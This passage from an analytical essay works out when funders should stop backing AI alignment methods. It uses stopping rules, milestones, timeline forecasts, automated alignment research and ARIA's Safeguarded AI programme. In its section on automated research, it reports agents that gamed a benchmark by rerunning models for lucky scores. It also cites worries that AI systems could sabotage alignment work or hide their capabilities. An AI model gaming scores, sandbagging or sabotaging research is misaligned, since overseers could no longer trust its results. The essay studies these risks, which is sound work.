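Feyerabend was right that nobody can defend waiting 2.2 years rather than 2.3, but the choice barely affects the result. A funder prepared to wait six years, however, would have done better never to start.

### Milestones that can change the decision

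The calculation so far assumes that the funder learns nothing until the method succeeds. A milestone lets the funder learn something earlier, but only if working methods and useless ones tend to get different results on it.

Suppose that the funder sets a milestone at the start that 80% of workable methods and 20% of the others would pass. Of the 400 methods, 80 of the 100 workable ones pass and 20 fail, while 60 of the 300 others pass and 240 fail. So only 20 of the 260 methods that fail are workable. If a method fails, the probability that it can work drops from 0.25 to 0.08, which is below the stopping point of 0.1, so the funder should stop at once.

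Now suppose the milestone is easier and 60% of the useless methods pass it. Then 120 of them fail, along with the same 20 workable ones, and the probability that a failed method is workable is 20/140, or 0.14. The funder carries on whether the method passes or fails, so the result doesn't change what it does that day, but it does change the later expiry date, as the table shows.

| | Others pass 20% of the time | Others pass 60% of the time |
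|---|---|---|
| Probability after a pass | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Probability after a failure | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Remaining wait after a pass | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |
| Remaining wait after a failure | none | 0.8 years |
| Value of the milestone to the funder | 1.20 | 0.16 |

The last row compares the expected net gain with and without the milestone, assuming the test is free. The hard milestone is worth more than a year of the project's funding, and the easy one is worth about two months of it. A funder could reasonably spend a lot on the hard test, for example by paying an outside group to write secret test prompts.

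A milestone's usefulness also depends on its timing. If the funder runs the easy test after a year without success, when the probability is already 0.17, a failure cuts it to 0.09 and the funder should stop. A demanding test therefore suits the beginning of a project, when the funder's confidence is still high. A method slightly past its stopping point may also deserve a few more weeks if an informative test is about to happen.

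Lakatos's preference for new predictions suits milestones, as a surprising prediction would probably fail if the idea behind it were wrong. Good and bad programmes can both easily explain a known result after the fact, so doing so should hardly change our confidence in a programme. The Matryoshka SAE's promise can be tested with new predictions, since a researcher can ask what else should improve if its explanation of why SAEs fail is right, and check whether it does. A better reconstruction score is a weak milestone because SAEs can get a good one even on random networks.

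### Several teams working on the same method

Economists model choices like this as "bandit" problems. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005), each player divides its effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one. A good risky option produces successes at random times, and a bad one never does. One of the paper's examples is health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug that may be no better than a placebo. Until the first success, players' confidence in the risky option falls by the same formula as above.

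For a single player, the stopping rule of Keller and colleagues is also the same, provided that *c* is what the same people would have produced on the safe option and *V* is the first payoff plus the gain from being able to use the method afterwards. Suppose that the safe option yields 1 a year, and that a working method yields a breakthrough worth 4 every two years on average, or 2 a year. If the funder discounts the future at 6.25% a year, the extra 1 a year is worth 16, and adding the first payoff of 4 gives the *V* of 20 used above. A funder who counted only the immediate payoff would stop at a probability of 0.5, and so would never back a method that starts at 0.25.

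In the model, players who act together should keep experimenting for longer than they would if each acted in their own interest. Suppose that two funders face these numbers and see each other's results. A success by either one helps both, so together they should continue until the probability falls to 0.056, after about 3.5 team-years of work. But each would prefer the other to pay. Keller and colleagues show that if the players switch between experimenting and waiting only a limited number of times, they stop at the level that suits one player alone, here 0.1, after 2.2 team-years. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) studied a later version with two players of unequal ability in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*. They found that the total amount of experimentation was the same in every equilibrium, though the expected speed differed.

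Laboratories publish many of their alignment results, and all of them would benefit from a method that worked, so a charity or government that counts the benefit to everyone should wait longer for a method to work than a company that counts only its own. This argument assumes that the method will work for every team or for none, and that every team sees every result. If a method might work on one laboratory's models and fail on another's, one team's failure is weaker evidence about everyone else's chances. If laboratories hide their failures, others will keep paying to repeat them.

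### Several methods competing for one team

A funder usually has to compare rival methods, as Lakatos insisted. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that in a wide class of such problems, the best strategy is to score each project separately and always work on the one with the highest score. This holds if the projects are independent and don't change while idle. If the methods cost the same and the funder needs only one success, the score here is λ*p*, the current chance of success per year.

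Suppose that method A is the one above, with a score of 0.125 at the start, and that method B has a 20% chance of working and a success rate of 0.4, for a score of 0.08. The team should begin with A. After 1.1 years without success, A's probability of working has fallen to 16% and its score to 0.08, the same as B's. The team should then split its time so that the two scores stay equal, at first giving B about 57%. So A gets all of the team's time for 1.1 years, half as long as it would with no rival.

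This is close to the advice of Motterlini's Lakatos to give most resources, though not all, to the better programme. The score also explains why a rival can take over before it has succeeded. The team starts on B when B has no results, because A has used up its best chances.

### Invented inputs

Nobody knows *p*₀, λ or *V* for a real alignment method, and Feyerabend could fairly object that a funder who invents these inputs has only moved the arbitrary choice from the waiting time to the inputs. The next table changes one input at a time.

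| Change to the example | Stopping probability | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 2.2 years |
| Starting probability 0.14 instead of 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.8 years |
| Starting probability 0.5 | 0.10 | 4.4 years |
| Success rate 0.25 a year instead of 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.2 years |
| Success rate 1 a year | 0.05 | 1.8 years |
| Value of success 10 instead of 20 | 0.20 | 0.6 years |
| Value of success 40 | 0.05 | 3.7 years |

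The expiry date depends heavily on the starting probability. Counting the same ten promises in two ways gives starting probabilities of 0.14 and 0.5, which lead to expiry dates of under a year and over four years, respectively. This is a reason to spend time on the reference class before arguing about anything else.

Supporters often answer a lack of results by saying that their method is slow, but with the other inputs fixed, no success rate gives an expiry date later than about 2.2 years. Although a slow method loses credibility more slowly, each year of work on it is also less likely to succeed and is therefore worth less. A supporter who wants more time has to argue for a higher starting probability, a larger prize or a lower cost.

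The prize, *V*, is the easiest input to inflate, because someone can say that a working alignment method might prevent a catastrophe. Raising *V* from 20 to 1,000 moves the expiry date from 2.2 years to about 10. But a prize that large would be just as large for every rival method that could prevent the same catastrophe. When skilled researchers are the scarce resource, *c* has to include what they could achieve on those rivals, so it rises with *V*. The size of the catastrophe is then a reason to spend more on alignment as a whole, but not to favour one method over another. *V* also depends on when powerful AI arrives, since a method that comes too late is worth less.

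Writing down the inputs lets other people challenge them one at a time, though it does not make them right. A funder could ask a supporter and a sceptic to give their own numbers in private and then compare the resulting expiry dates. A gap of six months hardly matters for the budget, but if the gap is four years, the funder can see which input causes it and look for a milestone on which the two predict different results. Over many projects, a funder can also check whether methods that its advisers gave a 25% chance of success succeeded about a quarter of the time.

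An expiry date should depend on work done rather than calendar time. A team half the size, with half the cost and half the success rate, would reach the same stopping point after 4.4 years. A sponsor who delivers only half the promised resources therefore has no right to hold the team to the original date. A method also can't succeed while the team is still building its tools. If that takes six months, the expiry date moves six months later and the expected net gain in the example falls from 1.35 to 0.85.

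### Partial successes

The simple model has only one kind of success, which proves that the method works. Real results are often less conclusive. For example, the SAEs' success in the auditing game does not show that they can detect deception in general.

Keller and Rady's *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits* studies a risky option that produces successes at either a high or a low rate, so one success is encouraging but doesn't prove that the option is good. Suppose that methods worth backing produce a notable partial success every two years on average, and other methods produce one every ten years. A partial success at the start would multiply the odds that a method is worth backing by five, raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.63. A year without one would lower the probability from 0.25 to 0.18. The simple model gives 0.17, a slightly larger fall, because it doesn't allow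 for successes from methods that aren't worth backing.

If supporters may choose afterwards what counts as a partial success, they can find one in almost any year, and an event that looks five times as likely for a good method as for a bad one may be no more likely at all. Before work begins, the funder should therefore list the kinds of result that will count. Partial successes also change how teams affect one another. Keller and Rady find an "encouragement effect", in which players experiment more than a single player would, because one player's success can draw the others back to the risky option. This can't happen in the simple model, because the pioneer learns everything it needs to know from the first success and gains nothing from the others' later work.

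### Failures that teach something

Some failures leave a team better placed to succeed. Smith and colleagues, for example, learned from the extra training on chat data where part of their SAEs' problem lay. Supporters can reasonably ask a funder to treat such a failure differently from a year in which nothing happened.

If the team identifies a cause of the first year's failure, and the funder believes this doubles the success rate, λ, from then on, another year's work becomes much more valuable. But the expiry date moves only from 2.2 years to 2.3, because the funder will now lose confidence sooner if the team still doesn't succeed.

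Supporters can also argue that the failure should raise the probability that the method works, which can be true of a particular failure but not of every outcome. The present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the hard milestone above, a 35% chance of rising to 0.57 and a 65% chance of falling to 0.08 average out at 0.25. A supporter who would be more hopeful after a failure must be less hopeful after a pass, and one who would be more hopeful after either has made a mistake. The funder can check for this mistake by asking, before the test, what the supporter would conclude from each result.

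### New variants

If a new variant counts as a new method, supporters can restart the 2.2-year period each time it runs out. SAE researchers propose new designs often enough that supporters could do this indefinitely.

Variants of one method share assumptions, so the failure of one is evidence against the others. Suppose the probability that SAEs can do the job at all is 0.5, and that if they can, each new design has an independent 0.5 probability of working. The first design then starts at the usual 0.25. If it reaches its expiry date without success, the probability that SAEs can do the job at all falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the second design starts at 0.2 and gets 1.6 years. The third gets 1.1 years and the fourth 0.7. The whole family gets less than seven years in total, however many designs its supporters propose.

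These figures depend on how much the variants have in common. If a new design drops the assumption that caused the earlier failures, the earlier record is weaker evidence about it, and the funder can start it at a higher probability. The supporter should have to identify that assumption and give evidence that it caused the failures. A confirmed prediction from the new design would count for more, because the funder could treat it as a passed milestone. A new name and a better reconstruction score would not extend the deadline.

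## What waiting costs when powerful AI may arrive soon

The expiry date of 2.2 years is based on the assumption that a success is worth the same whenever it comes. If powerful AI may be only a few years away, a late success can be worth nothing, and a year spent on the wrong method is a greater loss. Powerful AI here means a system so capable that its developers might be unable to undo a serious alignment failure.

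### What one method takes from the others

A laboratory that gives SAEs another year also gives them researchers, computing power and time with unreleased models that other methods could have used. The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of those resources.

Computing power is the easiest of these to quantify. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and paying customers. He assumes, rather than measures, shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. He notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded supply.

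If safety research gets 5% of a laboratory's chips, a method that takes a fifth of that share uses 1% of the total. That would leave fewer chips for the other safety teams, but the laboratory could make up the difference by moving a fiftieth of its capability research chips to safety. So how much one alignment method crowds out another depends partly on how the laboratory divides its chips between safety and capability research, which alignment teams don't decide.

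Experienced alignment researchers are hard to find. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* calls alignment a young field without many experts to give feedback. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* recruited 28 experienced researchers as a comparison group, and they had worked on technical AI safety for only 2.5 years on average. Anthropic's roadmap also acknowledged that interpretability work can run out of time before a new model's release. Each tool that auditors try in those weeks therefore leaves less time for others.

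### Results that come too late

The uptake lag is the time between a research result and its use on the systems that matter. After a detector works on a small open model, researchers still have to get it working on a frontier model, make it cheap enough to run, and persuade the people who deploy the model to use it. If powerful AI arrives before they finish, the detector won't affect the outcome.

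To account for this in the stopping rule, let *q* be the chance that powerful AI does not arrive during the lag. The funder should then stop once λ*p* × *qV* falls below *c*.

Suppose there is an even chance that powerful AI arrives within two years, and that the risk is the same every month until it does. The arrival rate is then about 0.35 a year, which gives roughly a 30% chance in any one year. With a two-year lag, *q* is *e*^(−0.35 × 2), or about one half. The value of success falls from 20 to 10, the stopping probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the expiry date moves from 2.2 years to about seven months. If *q* is below 0.4, the method isn't worth starting, because even the first month of work uses more resources than it returns.

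The lag matters as much as the forecast. If the chance of powerful AI arriving within two years is still 50%, a six-month lag would give the method 1.8 years. Supporters who want more time can therefore shorten the lag, for example by testing the method on a model that people already use.

### What the forecasts imply

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply changed its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The group's forecasts had changed more gradually earlier in the year. Its *Q1 2026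 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that replaces software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update changed little.

The biggest reason for the November change was an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. METR thought progress at Anthropic was about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance, and they have not settled why the model was wrong. Their methods give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warn that they wrote the post quickly.

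Other recent forecasts are also early. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. Inc. Russia reported in November that his colleague Shane Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, which makes the prediction hard to score.

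The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. The forecasts are for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records on other questions, is 2047.

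The next table applies these forecasts to the example method, with a two-year lag and work starting in January 2027. Each row assumes a constant arrival rate that matches the forecast.

| Forecast | Target | Chance of no arrival in two years | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*: 2027 | AGI, undefined | About 0 | Not worth starting |
| Lifland and colleagues: 65% before 2028 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 0.12 | Not worth starting |
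| Legg: 65% by 2028 | AGI | 0.35 at most | Not worth starting |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35% before 2028 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 0.42 | Under 2 months |
| Hassabis: 2028 or 2029 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 0.50 | 7 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute: about 20% by 2039 | Outperforms professionals, with a cost limit | 0.96 | 2.1 years |

The last row multiplies the panel's 25% by its 80%. Some of the gap between the rows comes from their different definitions. A company could hand its research to AI years before a panel agrees that AI is good and cheap enough in every office job. A method for checking AIs that do research must be ready before the first of these dates, so its funder should give the AI Futures Project's milestone more weight than the panel's. A method meant to protect the public from widely deployed systems might not be needed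 until later.

The panel also has reason to doubt its late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers only a short period, and accurate forecasts of the next benchmark don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI.

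A single new result can also move the date a long way. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI chooses which experiments to run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline, though the researchers deliberately chose tasks with quick, easily checked feedback. Adding their result to the AI Futures Project's earlier model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the example, that shortens the time to expiry from 1.3 years to six months. A funder who ties a note to a forecast should record which forecast and lag it used, so that the date can be updated when either changes.

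The assumption of a constant arrival rate also matters. If Hassabis were certain that AGI would come in 2028 or 2029, with every month equally likely, each month of delay would push a result further into that period, and the method would get about two months instead of seven.

### Why a funder should not shorten every deadline

The seven-month figure comes from halving the value of success while keeping the value of the work the team gives up at 1. That is right if the team's next-best project would bring its benefits at once, or has nothing to do with powerful AI. But if the alternative is another alignment method with the same two-year lag, an early arrival halves the value of both, and the expiry date goes back to 2.2 years. If the alternative would be in use within six months, the expiry date is one year. Short timelines are therefore a reason to move people towards methods that developers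 can use quickly, but a much weaker reason to drop one slow method for another.

Slow research is also useful mainly if powerful AI comes late, which it may. Suppose ten researchers choose between quick methods, useful only if AI comes soon, and slow ones, useful only if it comes late. Suppose also that each group's output grows with the square root of its size, the same diminishing return that Gan's scenario uses for computing power in capability research. At even odds, five researchers should work on each. If AI is 70% likely to come soon, eight or nine should work on quick methods and one or two on slow ones. The case for hedging depends on these diminishing returns. Without them, all ten should work on the methods more likely to be useful.

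Supporters of any struggling method can argue that it is worth funding in case powerful AI arrives late. The stopping rule limits this argument, because it would give the example method only 2.2 years even if powerful AI were certain to be decades away. If 2028 passes without powerful AI, a funder who dropped methods because of short timelines should reconsider them, because its reason for dropping them has weakened.

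Some programmes aim to be useful on either timeline. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", trained to explain the world and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. At first it would serve as a guardrail, estimating how likely an AI agent's proposed actions are to cause harm and blocking the risky ones. Later it would help people build superintelligent systems more safely. If powerful AI comes early, a partly finished guardrail may still help. The proposal makes large promises, including that the system becomes safer as it gets more computing power, so it would need milestones too. But funders could also ask researchers working on other methods to deliver something usable at every milestone. SAE researchers could do this by giving auditors a tool for finding unexpected behaviour each year, even if the full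 list of features is never completed.

### What a slowdown would buy

A negotiated slowdown would allow a later expiry date. Amodei has argued that slower capability gains could give researchers another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. In the example, a pause that rules out powerful AI for one year moves the expiry date from seven months to about nine, and a two-year pause moves it to about 15 months. The gain is smaller than the pause because the method still has a two-year lag and the funder still loses confidence as the work goes on without success.

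The extra time is worth more if safety research is productive, and nobody knows how productive it is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that promises to limit the monthly chance of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months. In his scenario, which he fits to the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model without protection would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all computing power going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the regulator needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, because development would normally take 18 and the promise allows 12 more. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

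By the same figures, the value of a year depends heavily on productivity. A year of full effort cuts the danger about 18-fold at 2.9 months per halving, but only about fourfold at half that productivity. These numbers come from a scenario, and Gan treats safety knowledge as a single stock that keeps protecting later models, whereas a real method may stop working on them. Still, productivity depends partly on which methods get the people and chips. A laboratory that spends a pause on methods that can't work gains little protection, so a slowdown makes it more important to stop the right methods.

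### The promise that AI will finish the research

Supporters of a slow method also respond to short timelines by arguing that AI systems will soon do the remaining work in months. OpenAI's Superalignment plan depended on this. The most direct evidence so far is a study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026.

The study covered ten known failures of language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it for scoring on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them. Before seeing a score, each agent had to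 write a short description of its method, which nobody could change afterwards. The system rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. But the check for side effects was loose enough to miss a fall of up to about 11 points, and the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

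The human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Five agents running for the full 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

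In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

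All of this work had a numerical score to improve. Carlsmith distinguishes such tasks from ordinary science, where people judge experiments and test predictions, and from conceptual research, where nobody can run a decisive test and people have to judge arguments by thinking them through. He is optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. He thinks progress there would help with the rest, for example by improving how people supervise AI work they can't easily judge.

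In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry more about work that is harder to check. An automated programme eventually has to estimate how likely it is that the next AI system is secretly working against its developers. That estimate depends on judgements that have no clear standard and on which people make systematic mistakes. Agents could then produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. The Anthropic study doesn't answer this worry, because it looked at failures that benchmarks already measure.

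Carlsmith lists other ways to fail. Power-seeking AI systems could sabotage the research or hide how good they are at it. There may be too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or companies may not put in the work needed to get good research out of capable systems. Even a company with excellent automated researchers could give them too little time or computing power before a more dangerous system arrives. He still thinks companies should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, because he doesn't want to rely on alignment being easy, powerful AI being far off or governments agreeing to a long pause.

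### Shelving a method or extending its note

If a supporter is right that agents will soon do the work cheaply, that is often a reason to stop paying people for it now. At its seven-month expiry date, the example method has a 0.2 chance of working. If agents will do the same work at a quarter of the cost in a year, the funder could extend the method at full price for that year and then switch to agents, or shelve it and let the agents resume it. If we ignore everything after powerful AI arrives, extending has an expected net gain of about 0.05 and shelving about 0.47. If the cheap agents never come, extending loses about 0.14 and shelving loses nothing. Extending would come out ahead only if restarting cost more than half a year of the team's present budget.

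Shelving a method does little harm only if the agents can pick up where the people stopped. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. Each condition had only one run, but the result suggests that written records help. Records of a shelved method should include the failures. Agents also tend to follow the most popular approach. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same kind of training. Someone would have to tell them to work on an unfashionable method, but this may not hurt their results much, since 30 runs in the study that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

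An extension makes more sense for work that agents can't yet do. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests and agents search for methods that pass them. A supporter who expects AI to finish the research could ask for a short renewal to write a test that a good method would pass and a bad one would fail. If nobody can write one, agents won't help much, because nobody will know how to check their results.

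## Who grades the milestone and what happens at expiry

The expiry dates worked out so far assume that the funder stops paying when the date comes. Whether that happens depends on how the funder pays out the money, who judges the result and what everyone agreed beforehand.

### Paying in stages

Many funders pay a small sum for a short first phase of a project and state what it has to produce. At a planned point called a stage gate, the funder looks at the result and decides whether to pay for a larger second phase. The funder can stop there even if the team did everything it was asked to do. One large example is the US National Science Foundation's X-Labs, which offer up to $1.5 billion in milestone-based funding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*.

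Suppose a project costs 18, is worth 60 if it works, and has a 0.25 chance of working. The average return is 15, so a funder who pays for it outright loses 3 on average. If a trial phase costs 1 and is as demanding as the hard milestone described earlier, 35% of projects pass and 57% of those are workable. A funder who then pays for only the projects that pass gains 4.7 on average, after the cost of the trial.

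All of that gain comes from turning projects away. If the funder pays for the main phase whatever the trial shows, it loses 4, compared with 3 if it had skipped the trial. If it still funds half of the projects that fail the trial, the gain shrinks from 4.7 to about 0.35.

### ARIA's £18m award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder of high-risk research. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's plans against a mathematical model of the world and block any plan too likely to break a written safety specification. One part of the programme would build the tools, another would adapt frontier models to write world-models and proofs, and a third would test the result in areas such as energy and transport.

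For the machine-learning part, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued in April, offered £1m in total to up to five teams of one or two people, who would have 3.5 months to write a full proposal. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18m to do the research in 2026 and 2027. ARIA warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams".

The second-phase call followed in June. ARIA asked applicants to propose a numerical measure for each technical objective, establish a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, and forecast how the measure would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. This was the right requirement, because it separates what the £18m would buy from what would happen anyway. But it was a small part of the application, in which up to 40 of the 50 pages were for the new organisation's governance, security and finances. Applicants also needed promises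 of at least £3.6m from other funders.

ARIA never made the award. The programme director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November, that every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, because it now expected many of the capabilities it wanted to "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. ARIA gave no date for the decision, but Dalrymple placed it close to the 1 October application deadline.

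This promise lapsed because the work had become less necessary. Nobody had shown that the method couldn't work, and ARIA wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. In the stopping rule's terms, the value of success, *V*, had fallen while the probability, *p*, had not. If ordinary AI would supply the same capability a year later, the £18m would buy only a year's head start.

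The reason for stopping was itself a promise about ordinary AI progress, with no test or date. Some later evidence supports it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, cites a benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs that provably met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language and on 44% and 27% in two others. But ARIA had also wanted AI to help experts build mathematical models of systems such as electricity grids, and results on short programs are weak evidence about that.

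Dalrymple, who designed the programme, said it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. An executive who was not running the programme suggested it. Stopping cost ARIA no more than the first-phase grants, about a twentieth of the main award, but applicants lost more. Teams without a first-phase grant may have spent weeks writing the proposal and finding other donors. A funder that cancels often should expect fewer good applications, so it makes sense to pay applicants to prepare them.

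ARIA moved the £18m to the programme's tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gave faster AI progress as the reason. She added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned second phase for applications in physical systems, but let first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

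The new cybersecurity call, worth £20m, uses much shorter stages. Three to six teams build security-critical software and prove that it has the properties they claim. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds for six weeks, an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break the software, and the builders use the last week to study the attacks and choose their next target with ARIA. No organisation may be both a builder and a red team. By December 2026, ARIA was taking further applications in quarterly batches and reserving the right to fund none of them.

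The programme also has a more conventional stage gate for the teams building its software and interfaces. In February 2025 ARIA offered them £14.2m over 27 or 30 months, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. To pass, the software teams would have to show that they had worked out and written down what the other teams needed. This is a fair test of a year's work, but it measures how well a team plans and could not show whether the finished system would be useful.

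### Evidence from energy and medicine

Most public funders intervene little after awarding a grant, but staff at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, can abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timetable. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to study this practice. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. The US National Academies judged this active management important to the agency but noted that it does not ensure success.

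Goldstein and Kearney's study is descriptive, and nobody can observe what an abandoned project would have achieved. ARPA-E's record therefore shows that a public agency can stop projects routinely, but not how often it stops the wrong ones. ARPA-E's managers also have two advantages over an alignment team. They judge other people's projects, and much energy research has physical targets, such as the cost of a battery. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think ARPA-style management suits research that has a definite mission and involves young technologies, in areas where the existing system overlooks good ideas. Alignment research arguably fits that description, but a manager who can stop projects still needs a way to recognise progress.

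The best evidence for patience comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, pays researchers for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and a researcher who fails a review gets two more years of reduced funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for a specified project over a shorter period, and funding ends if the renewal application fails.

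The economists compared 73 researchers whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH money. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI group before appointment, then compared how each group's work changed. They estimated that HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI researchers also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before appointment. Part of the gain may come from HHMI's larger budgets and prestige, or from its skill at picking people who were about to do well.

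The HHMI result supports patience with able people who are exploring. It gives weaker support for patience with a method that has failed a test, because HHMI researchers could drop a bad idea without losing their funding. HHMI funding also expires, but its five-year term and two-year phase-out would be too slow if powerful AI may arrive in three years. A laboratory could still copy the part that matters most by ending support for a method while guaranteeing the jobs of the people who worked on it.

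A laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Manso supports the same conclusion. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could refine a known recipe or try something different. Those paid for their later results explored more than those paid for results throughout. The threat of early termination discouraged exploration, and a guaranteed payment on termination reduced that effect.

### Why promises get extended

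In 1976 Barry Staw published the experiment that began research on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing choice because you made it. He asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, and the other half read that a predecessor had made that choice. All of the students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

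Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other groups, including students who had inherited a bad choice, gave the earlier choice about $8 million to $9.5 million on average. The extra spending appeared when the person dividing the money was also responsible for the failure, so bad news alone did not cause it.

Money already spent has a similar effect. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine a $10 million project to build an aircraft that radar can't detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a better one. Of the people asked, 85% would still spend the last 10% of the budget. When other people read about the same rival but no earlier spending, only 17% would put $1 million into such an aircraft.

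These decisions were imaginary, but there is some field evidence from banks. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. This helps to justify ARIA's practice of appointing programme directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) claims that the limit forces directors to cut projects that aren't working. Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple by then, but it was Dalrymple who had cancelled the award.

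Past work can be a good reason to continue when it has reduced the work that remains. If an SAE team has spent a year building tools and needs two months to finish a test, the funder should compare the value of the test with the two months, without adding the past year to that value.

Alignment methods are especially open to these pressures because the people who vouch for a method often run the test as well, as Anthropic did with its roadmap. They may sincerely believe that one more change will work, and they know better than anyone which thresholds the method can reach. The threshold can end up easy without anyone cheating, because a team that will lose its budget if it fails will naturally propose a test it expects to pass, and a funder without technical staff may not notice.

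### Judges, forecasts and defaults

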